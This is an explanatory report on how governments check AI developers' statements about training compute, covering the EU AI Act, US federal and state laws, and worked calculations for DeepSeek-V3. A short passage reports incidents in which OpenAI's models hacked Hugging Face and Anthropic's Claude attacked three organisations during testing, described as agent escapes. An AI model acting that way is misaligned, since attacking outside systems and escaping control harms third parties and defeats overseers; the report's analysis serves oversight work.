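# Undisclosed compute spending and developers' assurances to governments: how they are checked

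## What developers tell governments about computing power, and what can stay hidden

Companies that build advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, make statements to governments about the computers they use. Some are declarations of fact, such as how many chips the company runs or how much computation a new system took. Others are assurances, offered as a reason for trust, that the company is not building a certain kind of system or will hold one back for a time. Officials rely on both when they decide which systems to oversee. States that agreed to limit AI development would have to rely on each other's declarations and assurances in the same way.

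Most of the facts behind these statements are in private data centres and ledgers. Checking such statements is called verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. In the board's view, developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside oversight.

### Training compute and what it costs

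"Compute" is the industry's word for computing power. Training an AI model on large amounts of data takes arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Chips never sustain their theoretical top speed through a whole training run, and the share of it they achieve is called utilisation. Bills are usually in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

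Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These ranges imply a total of between about 86 million and nearly 400 million GPU-hours, and a cost of between roughly $130 million and about $1.2 billion.

Scarcity adds to the price of computing power. The price of a one-year H100 rental contract has risen 60% in a year, according to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis in the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that compute is Anthropic's largest expense, citing the prospectus the company published in October 2026 before its initial public offering. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing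 and related infrastructure was $8.95 billion, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of a year earlier.

Governments care about training compute because it roughly indicates what a model can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains that general performance improves predictably as developers use more compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that risk also rises with training compute, and estimates that training compute doubles roughly every six months. Some laws therefore impose duties above a compute threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

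Compute is also easier to monitor and control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that follow from this: outsiders can detect large installations, suppliers can refuse to sell, engineers can measure the quantity of compute, and only a few firms control the supply chain. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

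Even an accurate compute figure is only an indication of how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms raise capability without extra compute, and some specialised systems have shown impressive abilities with far less compute than the leading general models use.

### The final run and everything before it

When a developer gives a single compute figure for a model, it usually means the final training run, which produced the named version. Research compute includes that run and the work before it: smaller-scale experiments, failed attempts, models that are never released, and the use of older models to generate training data.

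Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs made up less than a quarter of research compute spending at three companies. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research spending from the prospectuses that both firms published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and estimated the cost of the final runs from public information about each model. Final runs came to 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, the share was 9.6%.

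These percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million; without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%. The OpenAI total comes from an even weaker source, investor documents from September 2024 that journalists saw and that used projections for the last quarter of the year. All three percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP. But even a large error would leave the final run as the smaller part.

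A regulator who watches only the final training run can misread the trend in compute use. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing it probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected research spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting everything a project spent leading up to the finished system.

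### Undisclosed and concealed

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they have. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power). The range is wide largely because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of its business.

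Spending is undisclosed if the company has not made it public, and concealed if a company or state hides it from someone entitled to know about it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the public version of Anthropic's prospectus omits the total of the company's future computing commitments. Journalists have published figures from $518 billion to $807 billion, based on different documents and different ways of counting. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an amended filing would normally supply the missing total before the shares go on sale. The total is therefore undisclosed for now. It would be concealed only if Anthropic withheld it from an official or investor with a right to it, and neither article suggests that.

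A developer that keeps a figure private is concealing it from a government only if the law in force entitles that government to it.

### Four kinds of claim

A developer's statement to a government about compute can give an amount, describe a use, deny that something exists or is happening, or make a promise, and each kind of statement needs different evidence.

A claim about *quantity*, such as "this model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP", is the easiest to check. The evidence already exists in the developer's logs and in the bills from its compute provider, the company that owns the data centre and rents out the chips. Most of the difficulty lies in definitions, and even an honest figure can mislead if its definition is unclear. For example, two models may differ only by a little extra training on top of a shared base, and someone has to decide whether the base counts once or twice. OpenAI's power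 figures are also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% chance that they cover only the computing equipment and a 10% chance that they include cooling and the rest of the building. If they include the whole building, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of about 1.7 million.

Checking a claim about *use*, such as "a fifth of our compute goes to safety", requires a record of workloads and agreement on how to label them. A workload is one job run on a set of chips, such as a training run, an experiment or a period of serving customers. Labels can be disputed because an experiment that makes a model more reliable may count as safety work or as product work. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all workloads and does not disclose how it decides the split, so Tom's Hardware could only set bounds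 of at least 66% on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving customers. The split can also change quickly, so a share that was accurate when reported may be wrong months later. Google, for example, moved compute from a team under Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known researchers, to another project. One proposed answer is verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a developer regularly reports how it divides its computing between uses and an outside auditor checks the report.

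Officials have nothing to inspect on the day a company makes *a promise* ("we will delay this system"). They can only ask whether its terms are precise enough for a breach to show. Much of the current debate concerns pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability. The think tank IFP would make pacing more specific by naming the automated research activities that carry severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and giving developers that cross a threshold incentives to move resources into serving users or into safety work. A promise in that form has a trigger and an observable consequence. Promises also come with conditions, and a conditional promise could lapse without anyone breaking it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's position as being that it will accept embedded evaluators, independent assessors who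 work inside the company with access to its systems and staff, but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

*An absence* ("we are not training such a model") is the hardest to show. A single secret training run would make the claim false, so an inspector needs a list of every place where one could be happening, and the company making the claim often supplies that list. The list has to cover more than developers' own buildings, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and a developer can rent more in another country. The five leading developers also account for less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch's central estimates for them add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million by the following May. Some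 of the remainder is in unlikely places. This spring, a dealer in computing power who was scouting rural America found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A small building cannot hold 40,000 chips, and a run on the scale of GPT-4.5 needs a large site and power supply that are difficult to conceal. Inspectors can therefore check a developer's claim that it is training nothing enormous far more easily than a claim that it is training nothing dangerous.

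Once a company's promise not to train takes effect, it becomes a claim that no such training is happening. If a company agrees in January not to start a large training run before December, a government checking in June has to find out whether the company is running one anywhere.

### Correct and complete

Suppose a developer declares one cluster (a group of chips working as a single system) of 20,000 chips. It says that a fifth of its compute goes to safety research and that it is training no model above an agreed size. Inspectors count 20,000 chips, read the logs, and find 4,000 chips on safety work and no oversized training run. Both claims are true of that cluster, but the developer also rents 30,000 undeclared chips abroad through a subsidiary and is training an oversized model on them.

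The declaration is accurate but incomplete, because the developer left out chips it should have declared. The omission undermines the claim of absence and also makes the safety share wrong, since a fraction is only accurate if the total is complete. With the omitted chips counted, the safety share is 4,000 out of 50,000 chips, or 8%, even though nobody falsified a log.

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states declare about their nuclear material, and IAEA (2013) sets out its right and obligation to verify that these declarations are both correct and complete. The aim is credible assurance that states divert no material from declared activities and have no undeclared ones. The agency's board had reaffirmed in 1995 that inspections should cover both, according to a US Department of Energy booklet (2021).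 An IAEA article on what it calls the completeness problem concludes that inspectors cannot deal with it effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, but a state or company with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

### Who might hide spending, and who has good reason to keep quiet

A developer might hide compute from a regulator to stay under a legal threshold, or to continue work that it said it had stopped. Having a motive does not show that any company has done this. Companies also have reason to overstate their compute, which a checker who looks only for understatement will miss. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told reporters that firms announce large data centres and then build significantly less.

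Developers have a clearer motive to hide their compute spending from rival firms. Most research compute goes on finding out what works, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. How a developer divides its compute is a clue to where it has found something worth pursuing. Rivals do watch each other's compute, and a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of what OpenAI claimed for itself.

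States have the strongest reasons to hide computing power. Major powers increasingly treat advanced AI as a national security priority, and a government that secretly broke an agreed limit could gain an advantage while others held back. A government that is complying may also refuse inspection, because of what the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity reveal other strategic information. From outside, a state protecting a lawful military programme can look much like one breaking an agreement.

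Companies can also object to disclosure on security grounds, since revealing where the most valuable models are held would help a thief or a saboteur. They can cite trade secrets, for the reason Denain and Wu give, and investor confidence. OpenAI's memo suggests that companies expect investors to compare developers by their computing power, so a partial or badly defined figure could move a share price for no good reason. However, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that developers should publish how far they have automated their own research, because this would help the public, policymakers and outside scientists respond better.

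Developers' arguments for secrecy are strongest against publication. They are weaker against a confidential report to an official who is entitled to the information, though how much weaker depends on whether that official can keep it secure. Sastry and colleagues, who favour a larger role for compute in AI policy, list leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among its risks.

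## What the law makes developers declare, and what a false statement costs

As of December 2026, the European Union has broad rights to information about developers' compute. California and New York use compute to decide which developers they regulate, but ask those developers mostly about safety. The US federal government briefly imposed a stronger reporting duty than any of these, covering training runs and the computers used for them, until President Trump ended it in January 2025.

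### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. It places duties on the "provider", the company that develops such a model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever that company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises providers through its AI Office.

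The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the test. If training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and misuse.

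A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable or influential as those above it.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now low for a leading developer. In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions, while the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is about $130 million. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which four outside researchers wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and leave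 the regulator unable to examine the newest ones properly. The Commission can change the threshold, but the July 2026 text of the Act kept it at 10^25.

The threshold also applies to the compute behind a single model, which is much less than a developer's total research compute. The Joint Research Centre study proposes counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of a model in use. Under that definition, an abandoned experiment does not count towards any model's total. A company could therefore report every model accurately without disclosing most of its research spending.

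### When a developer knows it will cross

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold.

The second condition matters because a large run crosses the threshold quickly. An H100 chip has a theoretical top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, 40,000 of them, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a week. If the two weeks started only at that point, the Commission might not be notified until three weeks into the run.

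A developer planning such a run knows long before that. *Training Compute Thresholds* considers when a provider could be certain, and recommends the moment when the company commits resources to training. The paper argues that nobody spends that much on computing without planning, so by the time a company has allocated the chips, it knows roughly how large the run will be. The researchers based this on limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

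They give two estimates of how early that moment comes. In one passage, developers have enough certainty one to three weeks before the main training phase begins. In another, they typically settle the allocation of compute three to four weeks before. The difference determines whether the Commission is notified before training starts. A provider that knew four weeks ahead would have to give notice two weeks before the start, while one that knew only a week ahead could wait until a week after it, which in the example above is about when the model crosses the threshold.

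Early notice has limits too, because the Commission learns a model's size but little about its dangers before the model exists. The study therefore proposes a first notice when the company allocates the compute, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. Providers would state the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the model. With those details, an official could recalculate the FLOP figure instead of accepting it, and compare the date of the notice with the date the company reserved the chips.

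Developers increasingly keep training the same model or build a new version on an old one, so it is less clear which training run the notice should describe. The Commission's guidelines partly answer this for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

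### What the Commission can demand

The notice under Article 52 is the only compute information that a provider must send without being asked. Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act also require the provider to keep technical documentation covering the model's design, its training process, the computing resources used to train it and its energy consumption, but the AI Office sees this documentation only if it asks.

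An energy figure may not be an independent check on a compute figure. *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, explains that a provider that does not know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources used. If the provider has understated its FLOP, an energy estimate based on that number will also be too low. The two figures will then agree even though both are wrong, so metered electricity would be better evidence.

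The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of the possible fines. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

Those words cover correctness and, to a degree, completeness. A provider that reports half of a model's true FLOP has given incorrect information. If the Commission asks for every cluster used for the model and the provider leaves one out, the answer is incomplete. But the Commission has to ask, because the Act does not make companies register their data centres. An official who asks about one cluster may get a truthful and complete answer and still not know that another exists.

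The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for negligence, without proving that anyone meant to deceive it. It must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under the official text of Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a developer can be fined up to 3% of turnover for failing to comply with an information request or for giving false or incomplete answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum for failing to comply, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match a separate rule about AI systems, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes.

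The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. The Commission can use this power to test what a company has filed, but evaluations are less suited to checking claims about compute. They measure what a model can do, and a model may have taken more or less compute than its abilities suggest. Access to the machines would reveal more. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would have let the Commission inspect hosting infrastructure as well as code and model weights (the trained parameters).

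The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and checking compute declarations is only part of that work.

### The first requests

The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

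The Commission sent its first binding requests for information before the end of August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, while Mondaq dates them to the 29th. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). According to Mondaq, some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and others went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. By that account, the Commission did not ask any company how much compute it had used.

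The Commission did not accuse anyone of breaking the law in its requests, and it was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

A more serious case began with security incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission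 was assessing the replies. It has not fined either company.

The case may settle whether the Act applies to a model that its developer has not released, which matters a great deal for undisclosed compute. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree on this. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another way the Act could apply, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

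Under the *General FAQ*, a model counts as being on the EU market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU. But a company that uses a large model only for experiments in its laboratory could argue that the model never reached the market, so it had nothing to notify. Such a model is also the hardest for outsiders to discover.

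### The federal duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, avoided this problem because its reporting duty began with development. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Companies developing, or planning to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training activities, security measures and safety test results, and who held the model weights. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

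The order also required companies to report large computing clusters, including each one's location and computing power, whether or not they were training anything on it. An official could then have compared a company's declared training runs with its declared clusters and asked what the remaining capacity was used for. The EU has no equivalent requirement to report clusters.

The threshold for clusters was a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, but the order did not specify the number format. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit precision common in training, but only 50,000 at 8-bit precision, where each chip runs twice as fast. Epoch AI's range for the GPT-4.5 cluster, 40,000 to 100,000 chips, lies almost entirely between those two figures, so the same cluster could have been over or under the limit depending on which precision its owner used.

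In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. Companies would have had to declare any qualifying run or cluster planned for the next six months, much earlier than the few weeks' notice that the European study envisages. The department never finalised the rule, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The Defense Production Act would have let the government check these reports by inspecting a company's records and premises and taking sworn testimony from its staff. The maximum fine for wilfully refusing was only $10,000, but refusal could also bring up to a year in prison. Lying to a federal agency is a separate crime that carries up to five years in prison.

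### The state laws

States have written most of the American rules since then, first California and then New York. Illinois legislators have taken up the subject in SB 315, and members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and regularly send it summaries of the risks they have found in using their models internally.

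That last duty covers unreleased models more clearly than the EU's rules do. But SB 53 does not require a developer to file a FLOP total, a list of data centres or a breakdown of its computing. Compute determines whether the law applies, and the developer calculates the total itself. A company that wrongly put its largest model just under 10^26 FLOP would have no reason to send the state anything that might reveal the mistake.

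The law's ban on false statements is also narrower than the EU's. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. For larger developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. A false compute figure would break the rule only if it misled people about one of those subjects. A false claim that a model is too small to be dangerous might do so, but an inflated number in a press release probably would not. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, whereas in the EU a careless mistake can lead to a fine.

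New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53. It uses the same compute threshold, requires developers to publish a safety framework, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. That office could become a more active supervisor than its California counterpart, which mainly receives documents.

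Neither law makes a developer hire an outside auditor. SB 53 only requires it to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the bill requires a state agency to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models, by 1 January 2028. Another California bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 text require AI auditors to enrol with the same agency and would let the public report auditors' misconduct. Testing a model's behaviour, as SB 813 envisages, would not by itself establish how much compute went into it.

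| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 per second | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Compute facts for the authority | Proof of crossing the threshold; other records on request | Training activities; location and power of clusters | No routine figure | No routine figure |
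| Power to test a filing | Can demand records and evaluate the model | Could inspect records and premises | Mainly receives; attorney general can sue | Office assesses developers; attorney general can sue |
| Compulsory outside audit of compute | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10,000, or up to a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
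| In force | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | October 2023 to January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The fine beside the cost of the run

The state fines are tiny compared with the spending they are supposed to police. California's maximum for one violation, $1 million, is less than 1% of Epoch AI's low estimate of the cost of training GPT-4.5 ($130 million) and less than 0.1% of its high estimate ($1.2 billion). Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 works out at about $2 million an hour, so California's maximum equals about half an hour of that spending, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation equals about an hour and a half.

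A company might still want to avoid the lawsuit, because the attorney general could obtain internal documents, and customers and investors would read about the case. But the fine alone gives a developer little reason to report a run it would rather hide.

The EU's maximum fine is a percentage of turnover, so it grows with the company. At a turnover of about $4.3 billion, the maximum equals the low estimate for GPT-4.5, and at $40 billion it equals the high one. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is a fixed €15 million, which could be severe for a small firm that had raised a lot of money but had few sales.

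These are maximum fines, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A company deciding whether to lie would also multiply the fine by its estimated chance of getting caught. With a $600 million fine and a one-in-ten chance, the expected fine would be $60 million, less than half the low estimate for the run.

Besides fining a developer, the Commission can in serious cases restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq notes. A developer that had spent $1 billion on training might lose more from that restriction than from the fine. The threat matters much less to a developer that never planned to release the model.

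## Checking a declared figure against the arithmetic and the accounts

A developer's chance of being caught depends partly on how much an official can work out on paper. Every training run has a chip count, a duration, a model size, a quantity of data and a cost. These figures constrain one another, so a developer that falsifies one may have to falsify others to match.

### Two ways to count one training run

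The first method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Chip utilisation for language models normally falls between 20% and 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*. The chips spend the rest of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

The second method starts from the model:

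training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads. For each token, the chips first run the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. They then run backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. These figures count only active parameters, meaning those used for that token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks.

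This formula leaves out some computation, mainly the calculations that relate the tokens in a long text to one another, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a detailed calculation.

*Training Compute Thresholds* recommends the hardware method for regulators. The method works for any training technique, and developers are usually less protective of chip counts than of a model's design and data. However, it misses work done on other companies' machines, such as when a developer pays to generate training data with another firm's model. Logs for each chip are also unwieldy, because some piece of hardware fails about every half an hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. The paper therefore suggests accepting averages for the whole cluster, which are easier to file but give an inspector less detail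 for spotting discrepancies.

To turn compute into money, a checker multiplies GPU-hours by an hourly price.

### DeepSeek-V3, worked through

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to try all three calculations. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about the same 16-bit speed. The main training phase took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total cost of $5.576 million.

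V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model-based formula therefore gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware method converts 2.788 million GPU-hours to about 10 billion chip-seconds. If each chip had run constantly at its peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would have been about 10^25 operations. The model-based figure is 33% of that, well inside the normal range for utilisation, so the two sets of numbers are consistent.

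Whether the figures fit depends on which peak speed the checker uses. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit precision, which doubles the peak and halves the implied utilisation to about 16%. An official who knew the GPU-hours but not the model's size could apply the normal utilisation range of 20% to 60% to the 8-bit peak and estimate anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the total calculated from DeepSeek's own figures is only about a third of the threshold.

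In an outside check of DeepSeek's figures, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The GPU-hours prediction was roughly 10% below what DeepSeek reported. The paper's cost estimate of $2.9 million was much further off because it assumed a much lower price for computing. Dollar figures are therefore a weaker check than GPU-hours unless the checker has the actual bill.

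Few developers publish as much as DeepSeek did. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects figures that several developers disclosed. The last two columns of the table below apply the model-based formula and a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s to those figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Training compute | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
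| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.788 million | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 29% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 5 billion | not listed | 2.1 million | cannot calculate | cannot calculate |
| MiniMax-M1, one stage only | 46 billion | not listed | about 258,000 | cannot calculate | cannot calculate |

Apertus passes the same test as DeepSeek-V3. For gpt-oss, a checker has only the GPU-hours, which correspond to between 1.5 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at normal utilisation.

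Another limitation is that comparing a declared figure with the chip count and the dates confirms nothing if the figure was calculated from them. MiniMax reported using 512 chips for three weeks in a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Its figure of 258,048 GPU-hours is exactly 512 chips multiplied by the 504 hours in three weeks, so it looks like a calculation from round numbers and not a measurement. The figure also leaves out the earlier stage, in which MiniMax trained the model on 7.5 trillion tokens.

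### What $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek said in its report that the cost covered only the official training of V3, and excluded earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The $2 rate is an assumed rental price, so the total does not show what the company paid for its chips.

During V3's final tuning, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from its R1 series by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use V3 as their example of misleadingly narrow accounting, because the reported cost leaves out the cost of training R1. They conclude that the true cost was much greater, although DeepSeek had not published the R1 figure needed to calculate it.

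Denain and Wu found that final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute spending at other developers. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share, its $5.576 million cost would imply total research compute spending of roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is an illustration, since DeepSeek may have worked quite differently, and it covers only computing, not salaries or chip purchases.

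V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would keep the cluster of 2,048 chips busy for about 57 days. Over a full year the same chips could supply nearly 18 million GPU-hours, more than six times as many. An official who checked only the V3 figure would find it plausible but would not learn how the cluster was used for the other ten months.

### How far apart two honest estimates can be

*Training Compute Thresholds* proposes that a regulator ask each provider for both estimates and compare them, which it calls a test of concordance. The two estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2 even when the provider is honest. A difference of more than a factor of 10 would be implausible, and the paper proposes treating it as evidence that the provider broke the rules. The regulator could then ask for the inputs to each formula and a fuller justification.

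Suppose a regulator estimates that a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the developer declares 9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. The gap is less than sixfold, which is too large for ordinary error but too small to count as evidence of a breach by the study's standard. The regulator would have to ask for more records before accusing the developer.

The test catches a developer that changes one number without adjusting the others to match. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 12.5 million H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. If the developer declares the true size and data but only 6 million GPU-hours, the implied utilisation is 83%, which is far above the normal range and should prompt questions.

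If the developer halves both the tokens and the GPU-hours, the declaration shows 15 trillion tokens and 6.25 million GPU-hours. Both methods then give 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the model appears to fall below the EU threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* acknowledges that the comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting because the provider supplies all the inputs.

Published models are a little harder to lie about. DeepSeek released V3's weights, so anyone can count its parameters, though not the tokens it was trained on. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, and V3's declared total is close to what that rule suggests for 671 billion parameters. But Apertus used more than 200 tokens per parameter, so a declared token count could be ten times too low and still look normal.

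### Electricity and test scores

A checker can avoid this problem by using evidence that the developer did not write, such as electricity meter readings. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests estimating chip-hours from the energy a training run consumed and comparing the result with the declared figure. If we assume for illustration that each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours would need about 4.2 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading of 8 gigawatt-hours would suggest nearly twice as many chip-hours as the company reported.

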